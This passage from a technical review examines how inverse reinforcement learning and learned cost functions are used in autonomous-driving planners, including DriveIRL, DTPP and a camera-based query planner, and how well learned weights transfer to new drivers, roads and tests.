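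The average prediction error was 9.91 metres with one cost function, 8.67 with three clusters and 6.46 with the 19 most similar trajectories. The last figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried various numbers of trajectories and reported the best result. Using only the closest match worked best in a test with artificial data, but averaging over more trajectories helped on real roads, which the researchers attribute to noise and a shortage of data. Weights from one short recording are apparently too unreliable to describe a driver well.

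Sun and colleagues also asked ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving to watch 60 videos of trajectories generated with the three clusters' cost functions. The students said whether each driver was trying to keep to a desired speed, trying to minimise acceleration, or showing no preference. Their answers matched the clusters well. This is some evidence that people can recognise a cost function's priorities from the driving it produces, which is different from predicting the driving from the weights.

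The clusters may still reflect the roads as well as the drivers. The researchers pooled the trajectories from the two roundabouts and grouped them by speed, acceleration and jerk, all of which depend on the layout of the junction. If most of the trajectories in one cluster came from Germany, its "driving style" might describe the German roundabout. The researchers do not report how the clusters divide between the two sites.

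### Cautious, normal and aggressive drivers

In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) use driving styles to create realistic simulated traffic for testing autonomous vehicles. They classify drivers by how much time they spend at low, medium or high risk, based on the time headway and how quickly the car is closing the gap ahead. In a set of motorway recordings, they classified 7,776 vehicles as normal, 2,297 as cautious and only 7 as aggressive. They then used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for each group. Five of the ten weights are shown here. A positive weight means that drivers prefer more of the feature.

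| Feature | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −2.86 | −1.36 | −4.41 |
| Lateral acceleration | 2.90 | 4.49 | 10.10 |
| Longitudinal jerk | −2.82 | −3.28 | 6.19 |
| Headway to the car ahead | 0.17 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| Distance from lane centre | 1.98 | 1.38 | 7.46 |

The headway weights fit the labels, since cautious drivers prefer longer gaps and aggressive ones shorter gaps. Other weights make little sense if read literally, since they suggest that aggressive drivers dislike speed most and that all three groups enjoy lateral acceleration. Wang and colleagues write that normal and cautious drivers favour staying close to the lane centre, but the positive weights mean the opposite. The aggressive group also has only seven vehicles, so adding a few more could change its weights considerably.

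They then trained a driving policy for each style and tested it in closed loop, with one policy controlling every vehicle. The table shows the results for the normal style.

| Training method | Reached the end | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 26% | 63% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning, one vehicle at a time | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| The same, with pre-training on recordings | 64% | 23% | 13% |
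| Pre-training, then all vehicles learning together | 91% | 2% | 7% |

The last row shows transfer to new recordings from the same motorway map, since the test data were the last two of 13 recordings made there. The paper describes this as strong generalisation to unseen data. The big improvement came from training all the vehicles together, since the two versions with pre-training use the same learned rewards. To show that separate styles help, the researchers would have to compare the results with those of a policy trained in the same way but with one reward for all vehicles. The styles did affect the simulated driving, however. In the full version, 14 per cent of aggressive vehicles collided, compared with 3 per cent of cautious ones.

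Classifying drivers by headway makes it especially easy to confuse differences between drivers with differences between situations. Headways shrink in dense traffic, so the same commuter could count as cautious early on Sunday and normal on Monday morning. IRL would learn a "cautious" reward from quiet roads and a "normal" one from busy roads, even if the drivers were the same people. Comparing each car's headway with those of its neighbours at the time would reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues recognise that drivers' preferences may depend on the situation, and they suggest future work on rewards that adapt to it.

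### Separating the driver from the situation

None of these datasets is well suited to separating the two effects. Volkswagen's recordings cover several situations but probably very few drivers, since Rosbach recorded them with a colleague's help. The NGSIM recordings have thousands of drivers, but each drives the same stretch of motorway once. Koev, by contrast, knows the priorities of the mixed experts in his simulations because he set them.

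To separate the driver's effect from the situation's on real roads, researchers need recordings of the same people in several situations, with several people in each. They could then fit weights that combine a part for the driver with a part for the situation, and test them on a driver from the training data in a situation where the training data included only other drivers. If the driver's part improved the predictions there, it would describe something about the person's driving that carries over between situations.

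The existing motorway recordings allow an easier check. If personal weights mainly describe drivers, two cars travelling close together should have weights no more alike than two cars recorded ten minutes apart. If nearby cars' weights are clearly more similar, the surrounding traffic has probably influenced them.

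## Hand-made and learned features in urban planners

A cost function for city driving has to handle more situations than one for a motorway, because a single trip can include junctions, pedestrians and queues. Four urban planners published between 2022 and 2026 differ in how much of their cost function a person can interpret. One uses seven named features with constant weights, while the newest computes its entire cost from latent features. In all four, hand-written code generates the candidate trajectories, so some of the good driving may come from that code rather than the learned cost.

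### DriveIRL: a readable filter and a learned score

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that Motional tested on public roads. Its generator produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the planned route, with constant accelerations from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to 1.5 m/s². A safety filter removes the dangerous ones, and a neural network scores the rest.

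The filter rejects a candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. It assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², while the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes gradually up to 2.5 m/s². Suppose that two cars are travelling at 10 m/s, one behind the other. The front car stops after 14.3 metres and the rear car after 33.5 metres, so the filter accepts a candidate that keeps a steady speed only if the gap is at least 20.7 metres. If the gap is smaller, the filter removes the candidate before the network scores it.

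The network receives six features, which Phan-Minh and colleagues call "relatively interpretable". They removed each one in turn and ran the planner in 1,000 simulated scenarios. Safety and comfort scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Feature removed | What it measures | Safety | Comfort | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.1% |
| Time to collision | Seconds until the car would hit another road user | 0.865 | 0.790 | 5.5% |
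| Car-following information | Gap to the vehicle ahead and both speeds | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.4% |
| Maximum jerk | Largest jerk along the trajectory | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.1% |
| Maximum lateral acceleration | Largest sideways acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.5% |
| Past coupling | The planned trajectory joined to the car's last second of movement | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.5% |
| Speed limit | Difference from the limit, and whether the car exceeds it | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.2% |

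Time to collision clearly matters, since removing it raised the number of collisions from about 1 to 55. Past coupling matters for comfort. The evidence is weak for some of the other features, although Phan-Minh and colleagues conclude that all six are important. The difference between one collision and five could easily be chance, and removing maximum jerk brought the driving slightly closer to the human's.

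The network turns each of the six features into a score between −1 and 1, multiplies it by a constant weight and adds up the results. This final step is linear, but an attention mechanism first lets each score depend on all the other features. The score labelled "jerk" could therefore change because the car ahead is braking. The network has about 88,700 parameters, so the six weights are little help in predicting how it will rank two trajectories.

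The researchers also tried a version that kept the features separate. An engineer could examine each score without considering the other five features, which makes this version much easier to interpret. However, the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent, and the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.784. This is a rare estimate of how much performance is lost by making a planner easier to interpret, although the simpler version also seems to use a different type of network. A network that received all the features as one long list had a collision rate of 0.9 per cent and the lowest safety score, 0.816. Separating the features at the start and letting them interact later worked better than either alternative.

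### How much the filter contributes

The training data came from about 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas, which the researchers divided into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds. They mainly wanted the planner to learn to follow traffic, so they removed scenarios with lane changes. In about 90 per cent of the remaining scenarios, the car drove straight ahead, and in 29 per cent it didn't move.

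The evaluation compared DriveIRL with a standard car-following formula and with a car that stays in its lane at constant speed, using 3,000 held-out scenarios from the same city. The planner's own car was simulated in closed loop, but the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Difference from human driving | Collisions | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
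| DriveIRL with filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 2.20 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 2.35 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Car-following formula | 0.891 | 0.898 | 4.48 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 3.96 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The car-following formula avoided nearly all of the constant-speed car's collisions. It collided in about 15 scenarios, compared with 9 for the learned score and 3 for the learned score with the filter. The learned score made a much larger difference to how closely the car resembled a human driver than to collisions.

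The filter contributes more than this comparison suggests, because a similar check is also used in training. The human's exact trajectory is not among the candidates, so the researchers remove candidates that might be unsafe and use the remaining one closest to the human's as the demonstration. When they skipped the removal step, the trained model's collision rate rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. Much of the network's safety therefore depends on a hand-made rule, even when it drives without the filter.

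### What the Las Vegas Strip can show

Motional then tested DriveIRL on the busy Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over in places where the rules required it, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it.

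These distances are too short to measure the filter's effect. Even if the filter made no difference, both cases of undesired behaviour would occur in the unfiltered drive by chance nearly one time in three. Takeovers were also mandatory in some of the more unusual situations, such as construction zones and giving way to emergency vehicles, so the drives did not test those.

The drives were still a more demanding closed-loop test than a simulation with replayed traffic, because real drivers cut in, braked and reacted to the car. But they show transfer only to new traffic in the training city. The team had tested the planner in simulations of the same route before the public drives, and adjusted the thresholds in its metrics according to what worked on the Strip. Traffic there is slow, and the car exceeded 9.6 metres per second (about 35 km/h) in fewer than one in five of the recorded scenarios.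 Success there is weak evidence that the planner would work on faster roads or in a city where drivers leave different gaps.

One of the team's videos shows the car changing lanes smoothly, although the training data excluded lane changes. This is probably due more to the generator than to the learned score transferring to a new manoeuvre. The generator draws every candidate along the planned route, so if the route moves to the next lane, all the candidates do too, and the learned score is only used to choose among them.

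### A linear cost with seven features

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, from the group that studied drivers on Highway 101, describes an urban driving planner with a linear cost function. Its seven features are the difference from the speed limit, maximum acceleration, maximum jerk, maximum lateral acceleration, headway, sideways distance to other vehicles, and predicted collisions. The planner divides acceleration by 5 m/s² and jerk by 10 m/s³ rather than by each dataset's largest values. These constants can stay the same in a new city, which avoids one of the scaling problems in the roundabout study.

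The cost is easy to read, but some of its inputs are not, because the planner calculates headway and collisions from a neural network's predictions of how nearby road users would respond to each of the 10 to 30 candidates. Someone could find that the car rejected a lane change because of predicted collisions, but not necessarily why the network predicted them.

The researchers kept the candidates and predictions the same and compared three ways of setting the weights: maximum-entropy IRL, maximum-margin IRL, and hand-tuning by an expert. Maximum-margin IRL looks for weights that rank the demonstration above its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Both learned versions were clearly closer to the recorded driving than the hand-tuned one, and maximum entropy was marginally better than maximum margin. The paper charts the differences but doesn't give the numbers. Measuring resemblance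 to the recordings favours the learned versions, as it does in Volkswagen's comparison with an expert's weights.

The same paper also replaces the linear cost with a neural network that scores the candidates directly:

| Scoring method | Final position error | Match with the recorded choice | Correct lane choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost, seven features | 2.78 m | 69.9% | 90.1% |
| Neural network | 2.91 m | 68.6% | 89.9% |

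The first two columns show each method's result for the best of its three most probable candidates. The small differences are not reliable evidence that the linear cost is better, but they also don't suggest that readable features made the planner worse. This comparison isolates the form of the cost better than any other in these four projects, because both methods use the same candidates, predictions and training data.

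However, training used only about 10,600 examples, and a larger dataset might favour the network. The test was open-loop and used 2,246 scenes from the same collection, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The demonstrations are the tracks of the car that the dataset labels as self-driving, so it is unclear how many of them a human drove.

### DTPP adds features without names

Zhiyu Huang, who had led that project, co-wrote *DTPP* a year later (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that a linear cost makes overly strong assumptions and that hand-made features can miss subtle parts of human decision-making. Its planner, also called DTPP, first generates up to 30 candidate trajectories for the next three seconds. It keeps the best five, then extends each in up to six ways to cover eight seconds.

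The cost of a candidate is the average over time of a weighted sum:

C = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(t)

where T is the duration and j runs over ten features. Four describe the car's own jerk, acceleration, speed and lateral acceleration. One measures closeness to other road users, as the sum of exp(−0.2d²) over them, where d is the distance to each in metres. The other five are latent features, which a neural network computes from the relative positions, headings and velocities of nearby road users. Another network sets all ten weights for each scene, much as Volkswagen's does.

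The team removed parts of the cost and tested each version on nuPlan, a public benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into a closed-loop score from 0 to 1. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one mode and react to the car in the other.

| Version | Score with replayed traffic | Score with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| Without latent features | 0.793 | 0.797 |
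| Without the closeness feature | 0.854 | 0.865 |
| With constant weights | 0.861 | 0.850 |

The latent features made the largest difference, but the only other feature that describes other road users is closeness, which ignores their speed. Closeness may also be a poor measure of distance. If d is the distance between the centres of two vehicles, cars side by side with centres 2 metres apart score 0.45, while two 4.5-metre cars touching bumper to bumper score only 0.017.

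The earlier linear planner used features for headway, sideways distance and predicted collisions, and DriveIRL used time to collision. Huang, Karkus and colleagues did not test DTPP with these features in place of the latent ones. Their ablation shows that a planner needs more information about other road users than one distance measure provides, but not that the extra information has to be latent.

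### A hand-written planner on the same benchmark

The main DTPP test has 200 scenarios of 15 seconds each, covering ten types of driving that were also in the training data. It is therefore a test of transfer to new recordings. PDM, a planner with a hand-written cost, did slightly better:

| Planner | Score with replayed traffic | Collisions | Score with reactive traffic | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
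| PDM | 0.906 | 3.5% | 0.915 | 1.5% |
| DTPP | 0.896 | 2.5% | 0.898 | 2.5% |
| TPP, which DTPP extends | 0.739 | 10% | 0.770 | 6.5% |
| Car-following formula | 0.640 | 16% | 0.617 | 15% |

Across the two modes, PDM and DTPP each had ten collisions. PDM's result shows that a planner can score well on nuPlan without latent features. But its designers wrote a cost that closely follows the benchmark's own score, so the result doesn't show that hand-made costs are better for driving in general. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's makers, also acknowledges that the benchmark's metrics reward conservative driving, sometimes more than an attempt to drive like a human.

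Learning the cost did help within DTPP. With the same prediction model and generator, a planner without a learned cost scored 0.739 in replayed traffic. Learning the cost separately from the prediction model raised the score to 0.813, and training the two together raised it to 0.895. The planner also uses the cost to choose which branches to extend, which affects the candidates it can compare. When the planner without a learned cost discarded branches to save time, its score fell from 0.739 to 0.321.

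DTPP's candidate generation mattered at least as much as its latent features. Versions that generated trajectories in a single stage scored 0.709 with a three-second horizon and 0.780 with an eight-second one, compared with 0.896 for the full planner. The generator also keeps every candidate in a target lane, so the cost function needs no lane-keeping term.

### Latent features in less familiar traffic

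*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) replaced the predictions in DTPP and similar planners with the movements other road users would actually make. This did not improve the driving. In one scene, DTPP avoided a pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate predictions but hit the pedestrian when it used perfect ones.

One possible reason is that DTPP learns its cost function and predictor together, so the latent features may have adapted to the predictor's usual errors. Switching to a better predictor might then require relearning the cost function. By contrast, headway in seconds means the same thing with any predictor, although a weight learned with poor predictions may still need adjusting.

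*Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a drop in DTPP's performance and attributes it to the planner overfitting the expert recordings, so that unfamiliar reactions from other road users disrupt its planning. But the drop is in the whole planner's performance, so it may not come from the latent features. The existing ablation shows only that latent features raised average scores in familiar types of driving, so researchers would have to repeat it in unfamiliar scenes to find out whether those features contribute to the drop.

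Candidate trajectories have a clearer effect in unusual situations. Distelzweig and colleagues extended PDM with trajectories into other lanes along the route. In one scene, the car had to make several lane changes to reach its goal, and of the five planners they illustrated, only theirs proposed a lane change. Their planner, which is rule-based and has no learned cost, set a new best result on interPlan, a benchmark of rare and highly interactive situations.

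Newer planners often use neural networks to generate the trajectories themselves. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) describes one that can pass its output to a separate module, which shifts the trajectories slightly and scores the results. *G2DP* (2026) tests another neural planner on nuPlan and then, without retraining, on interPlan and on drone recordings of dense city traffic.

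DTPP is hard to rank against these planners from its original results because its 200 scenarios are not one of the standard test sets. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), two of those standard sets have their own problems: the widely used Val14 consists mainly of basic driving, and Test14-Hard is biased against PDM because it consists of scenarios where that planner did badly. A high score on either may be weak evidence that a learned cost helps in rare situations.

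### Learning a cost from camera images

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) learns a cost from six cameras, whereas the other three planners start from a list of nearby objects and a map. Its generator produces 512 physically possible trajectories, grouped by similar intentions such as slowing down or turning left. A neural network gives each trajectory a cost from 0 to 100 at every time step in each of six possible futures. The researchers call the candidate trajectories "queries", since each is in effect a request for the network to estimate its cost.

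For the first second, the planner uses each trajectory's cost in the worst of the six futures, and after that it averages the costs across all six, weighted by probability. If a trajectory has a cost of 10 in futures with a combined probability of 90 per cent and 80 in the rest, the planner counts its cost as 80 during the first second and 17 afterwards. The planner then blends the steering and acceleration of the trajectories in each group, giving more weight to lower-cost trajectories, and follows the blend from the group with the lowest cost.

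All the features are latent, but the training rule is interpretable. The human's trajectory must cost less than each alternative by a margin that grows with the distance between them and jumps if the alternative hits something or leaves the road. The designers therefore put their safety concerns into the training rule instead of the cost's features.

A person can look at the costs and see which movements the planner considers dangerous, but not its reasons. Engineers can also add a readable rule on the road, such as a penalty for entering a junction when the traffic light reports that it is red. The formula is

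new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × 100

where E is 1 if the rule forbids the position and 0 if it allows it. This is still a penalty and not a ban, because the planner averages the costs over time. Suppose that a trajectory has six time steps, each with a learned cost of 20, and only the last breaks the rule. Its average rises to 33, which is still lower than that of a legal trajectory with a cost of 40 throughout. The researchers show the rule working in one example and do not measure how often it fails.

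### The same planner on German roads

Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues trained the planner on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, and tested it there and on 465 recordings from their own research car in Germany. These recordings total 2.58 hours and cover various places, times of day and traffic densities. The car's six cameras were arranged similarly to those in nuScenes but had different positions and optics. The researchers cropped the images so that the horizon and road appeared at about the same height as in training, but did not retrain any planner.

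The table gives averages over the first one, two and three seconds of each planned trajectory.

| Planner | nuScenes error | nuScenes collisions | German error | German collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3, an older cost-based planner | 2.11 m | 0.71% | not tested | not tested |
| DriveTransformer | 0.40 m | 0.11% | not tested | not tested |
| SparseDrive-S | 0.61 m | 0.08% | 4.22 m | 2.73% |
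| SparseDrive-B, a larger version | 0.58 m | 0.06% | not tested | not tested |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | not tested | not tested | 1.48 m | 0.87% |
| Query-based planner | 0.71 m | 0.07% | 2.31 m | 0.68% |

On nuScenes, the query-based planner is far better than ST-P3 but not the best on either measure. The best planners have nearly the same collision rate. The test has only about 6,000 frames, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is less than one frame.

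The German results are more informative because both the place and the cameras changed. The query-based planner had the fewest collisions, even compared with Alpamayo, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Alpamayo came closer to the human trajectories, despite using only one camera in this test. The test was open-loop, and the planners received a command to go left, right or straight. The researchers derived this command from the recorded car's position three seconds later, so it gave the planners a hint about the human's choice.

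The planner's collision rate was almost ten times as high in Germany as on nuScenes, and its position error was more than three times as large. The researchers also measured how often the learned cost function gave an unsafe candidate a higher cost than a safe one from the same scene. It did so 86 per cent of the time on nuScenes and 63 per cent in Germany. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the function lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over chance. The German recordings lacked the same kind of road map, which may make the two figures less comparable. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues conclude that the safety ordering generalises, but it did so only weakly.

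### Good results from a weak ordering

The planner's low collision rate in Germany must therefore have causes besides an accurate ranking of all the candidates. Much of its advantage over SparseDrive-S was already present after one second, when its average position error was 0.85 metres, compared with 2.38 metres for SparseDrive-S. Over such a short time, a car's position depends mostly on its initial speed. The generator starts every candidate from the measured speed, which may prevent many large errors before the cost has any influence.

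Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues also trained the same planner with different rules for the cost, which helps to separate its effect from that of the generator:

| Training rule for the cost | German collisions | Unsafe candidate ranked as more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human only | 1.71% | 56% |
| Collisions and leaving the road only | 1.48% | 66% |
| Both, as in the final planner | 0.68% | 63% |
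| Rule adapted from ST-P3 | 0.83% | 61% |

Even with the worst of these costs, the planner's collision rate was about one percentage point lower than SparseDrive-S's. That is half of the final planner's advantage, and it probably comes from the generator and other shared parts of the design. The other half depends on how the researchers trained the cost. The older ST-P3 rule also provides most of that half, so the researchers' new rule accounts for only a small part of the total improvement.

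The cost that ranked the candidates best led to more than twice the final planner's collision rate. This is possible because the ranking measure covers every pair of safe and unsafe candidates, but the car drives only one trajectory. A cost can order most pairs correctly and still rank an unsafe candidate first. On nuScenes, using the learned cost to rescore the blended trajectories before choosing one raised the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.15 per cent. The increase is only about five frames, but the result gives no reason to rely on the learned cost as a final safety check. DriveIRL's filter is a more predictable check because an engineer can work out in advance which gaps it will accept.

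## Testing learned costs outside the data they were fitted to

The German test of the query-based planner changed both the roads and the cameras and measured the whole planner, so its results only partly reflect the learned cost. Other researchers have tested costs and rewards more directly. One group reused a list of features from simulation on real motorways, another applied weights from a few car-following scenes to new ones, and a third used a reward from one racing track on another. None of them tested weights from one manoeuvre on a different one.

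### A simulated driver model on real motorways

An interaction-aware controller is a planner that predicts how nearby drivers will respond to each thing the car might do. It needs a model of those drivers, and some designers use a reward learned by IRL. Siebinga and colleagues argue that a controller can act dangerously if this model is wrong, so designers should compare the model with real traffic before putting the controller in a car. To show how, they rebuilt the driver model from a controller by Sadigh and colleagues. Its reward is a weighted sum of four features:

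- The squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's desired speed
- Closeness to the centre of a lane
- Closeness to the edge of the road
- Closeness to another vehicle, which follows a bell curve based on the distance between the two vehicles' centres

The recordings were 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD, the German motorway dataset. Siebinga and colleagues excluded lane changes to the right, because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free and no feature accounts for that rule. They fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change. A simulated driver with those weights then started from the same position in the same scene, while the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, which the simulated driver was given in advance.

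The test therefore uses the weights only in the scene where they were fitted, which makes it easier than any of the five kinds of transfer. Only the list of features carries over from a simple simulation to real traffic. Unfamiliar roads or drivers cannot explain a failure here.

### The choice of manoeuvre and its execution

The evaluation has two stages. The tactical stage checks which manoeuvre the model chose, such as changing lanes or staying behind the vehicle ahead. The operational stage covers only runs with a plausible manoeuvre and checks how the model carried it out, for example how much room it left.

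Siebinga and colleagues separate the stages because a prediction can have a small average position error and still include a crash. If two cars, each 2 metres wide, drive side by side in the middle of adjacent 4-metre lanes, the gap between them is 2 metres. A prediction that places one car 2 metres too far to one side may therefore put it into the other. Huang and colleagues' average test error on Highway 101 was about 2 metres, although much of it may have been along the road rather than across it.

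The tactical results were poor:

| What the simulated driver did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human did | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

All the human drivers changed lanes, and none of them crashed. The software checked for collisions first, so it counted a simulated run as a collision even if the driver changed lanes before hitting something.

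The table also leaves out 2,302 lane changes for which the learning algorithm found no usable weights. If these count as failures, the model reproduced only 24 per cent of the human manoeuvres. In 97 per cent of the failed fits, the algorithm was apparently moving towards a weight that rewarded drivers for not travelling at their desired speed. The researchers had set this speed to the highest recorded for each driver, so a driver who spent most of the recording stuck behind a lorry would seem to prefer going slowly. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that this kind of speed feature may not suit real traffic, although restricting the sign of the weight might have made some of the fits succeed.

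In the operational stage, the average inverse time to collision at the moment of the lane change was 0.19 per second for human drivers and 0.47 for the model, which correspond to times to collision of 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. The average time headway at that moment was 1.05 seconds for human drivers and 0.85 seconds for the model.

Both differences are statistically significant but small compared with the variation between lane changes (Cohen's d was 0.30 and 0.23). A minority of very late lane changes probably explains much of the difference in averages. The model's car following was more clearly wrong. Human drivers drift back and forth around a preferred gap, but most of the simulated drivers closed in on the vehicle ahead and tailgated it.

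### How a collision feature caused collisions

Siebinga and colleagues examined some of the runs by hand to find out why the model drove so badly. Many of the simulated drivers that crashed had learned from a human who moved into the left lane close to another car.

Suppose a driver is 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, so they would reach it in three seconds. In the left lane, a car 20 metres behind is travelling at the driver's own speed. The model's bell curve has a standard deviation of 15 metres along the road, so if its peak value is 1, the lorry scores e⁻², or 0.14. After a lane change, the car behind scores 0.41. By this measure, moving left almost triples the danger, even though only the lorry was getting closer.

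The algorithm can fit the lane change only by giving collisions a low weight. Moving left would still increase the collision feature, so the simulated driver stays in the right-hand lane. It drives into the lorry because collisions add little to its cost.

Even with a sensible weight chosen by hand, the same feature would probably have caused lane changes at the wrong time. Learning made the error worse, because the algorithm changed the weight to compensate for the faulty feature. Siebinga and colleagues don't expect more demonstrations to solve the problem. They recommend measures from research on human drivers, such as time to collision, which would rank the lorry as the greater danger in the example.

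This explanation is convincing for some of the crashes, but the researchers did not count how many followed this pattern. They also did not test the remedy, which would require replacing the distance feature with time to collision, refitting the weights and repeating the evaluation.

The planning period could explain many of the failures too. The simulated driver looks only five video frames ahead, a fifth of a second. Sideways acceleration is limited to 1.63 m/s², so a car travelling straight can move only about 3 centimetres sideways in that time. The model therefore scores a 4-metre lane change on its first few centimetres. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that some human lane changes benefit the driver only later, for example when a driver joins a slow left lane to overtake a lorry further ahead. They leave longer planning periods to future work.

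### Learning weights from pass-or-fail tests

Companies that develop autonomous vehicles often have scenario tests that check whether the car behaves acceptably in specific situations. In *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, Fischer, Werling and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW use the results of these tests in place of human demonstrations.

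A scenario test specifies the starting situation, the movements of the other vehicles and a condition that the car's trajectory must meet. The margin, m, is the amount by which the trajectory meets the condition. If a test limits acceleration to 3 m/s² and the car's acceleration peaks at 2.2 m/s², the margin is 0.8 m/s². If the margin is negative, the car has failed the test.

The method converts each margin into a probability of passing:

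P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

It then searches for the weights that maximize the product of these probabilities. Suppose one set of weights passes one test by 10 and fails another by 2, while a second set passes both by 1. The first set has the higher total margin, but its probabilities are almost 1 and 0.12, so their product is 0.12. The second set's product is higher, at 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, because a large success on one test cannot make up for failing another.

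This doesn't always work when margins have different units, since a test in metres may produce much larger numbers than one in metres per second. The algorithm therefore gives extra importance to any test the car is failing. It searches by randomly changing the weights and rerunning the planner in every scenario. It usually keeps changes that improve the result and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The search stops when the car passes every test.

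Scenario tests could supply information that motorway recordings lack, such as how to weigh the gap to crossing traffic. An engineer could write a test that requires a three-second gap in front of a crossing lorry, without finding a human to demonstrate it. Fischer and colleagues also show how to combine tests with demonstrations, but warn that the tests must require driving similar to that in the demonstrations.

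### Passing new car-following tests

Fischer and colleagues tried the method on car following, first in simulation. The cost function had four features:

- A penalty for being closer to the vehicle ahead than a standard safety rule allows
- The difference from a desired speed
- Squared acceleration
- Squared jerk

The researchers chose a set of weights by hand and used it to generate 40 trajectories, each of which provided two tests. The learned planner had to finish with at least as large a gap as the trajectory did, within a tolerance of 1 metre, and at least as high a speed, within 0.5 m/s. Half of the scenes were for training and the other half for validation.

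| Weights | Training tests passed | Validation tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 47.5% | 55% |
| Learned | 100% | 100% |

The validation result is encouraging because it shows transfer to new instances of the same manoeuvre, but the task was easier than learning from real drivers. The trajectories came from a planner with the same four features, so no feature could be missing and at least one set of weights was certain to pass. The sample was also small: with 20 successful validation scenes, a failure rate of up to 14 per cent is consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level.

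Passing the tests did not mean recovering the original weights. The next table scales both sets so that desired speed has a weight of 1:

| Feature | Weights used to create the tests | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| Desired speed | 1 | 1 |
| Acceleration | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Jerk | 0.0023 | 0.093 |

The learned weight on jerk is about 40 times too high, probably because the tests measured only the gap and speed at the end of the trajectory. The two planners might behave very differently when a car suddenly pulls out and smooth braking conflicts with safety. The learned weights would also mislead a reader about how heavily the original planner weighted smoothness.

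The speed feature could cause another problem outside car following. If v is the car's speed and u the desired speed, the feature is (e^(v − u) − 1)². It equals 364 at 3 m/s above the desired speed but only 0.90 at 3 m/s below, and it never rises above 1 however slowly the car drives. This shape makes sense when the car is already close to the right speed. But when a car pulls away from a junction, speeding up would hardly reduce the feature until the car approached the desired speed, so a planner that looks only a short time ahead might barely move the car.

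### The same method on recorded traffic

Fischer and colleagues then used recordings from a merging site in China, part of the INTERACTION dataset, but selected only car-following scenes. They had to change some of the features used in the simulation, even though the manoeuvre was the same. Human drivers often leave smaller gaps than the safety rule requires, so the algorithm learned a fixed safety distance along with the weights. The drivers' desired speeds were unknown, so the new cost function penalised differences from the speed of the vehicle ahead and included a small incentive to drive faster.

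The algorithm learned from only three scenes, each with one test for the gap and one for the speed. The planner passed all six tests from these scenes and 24 of the 30 from 15 other scenes. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the learned parameters generalise well. They point out that human drivers differ, so perhaps no single set of weights could pass all 30 tests.

That explanation is reasonable, but they could check it by fitting the weights directly to the 30 tests. If the best fit passed only 25, the original 24 would be excellent. If it passed all 30, the three training scenes were missing something the tests required. They also don't report how many of the 30 tests the initial weights would have passed. In the simulation, the initial guess passed more than half of the validation tests before any learning.

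The tests are also easier for cautious planners because the tests set a minimum gap but no maximum. A car could fall far behind the vehicle ahead, match its speed and pass both tests in many of the scenes. That would annoy the drivers behind it and invite others to cut in.

Because the site includes merging traffic, it would suit a test of the learned weights on a new manoeuvre. The planner in this experiment could control only the car's speed along its recorded path, so a full test would need one that can also choose where to merge.

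### A reward moved to another racing track

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a learned reward in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Their method starts from pairs of trajectories and a record of which trajectory in each pair is preferable. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how closely a reward agrees with these preferences. Without ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. A reward that agrees on nine pairs out of ten scores 0.8.

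An algorithm cannot easily maximise this coefficient, because it jumps whenever a pair changes from wrong to right. Soft-TAC, the researchers' new training method, uses a smooth version. Each pair contributes

y × tanh(R_A − R_B)

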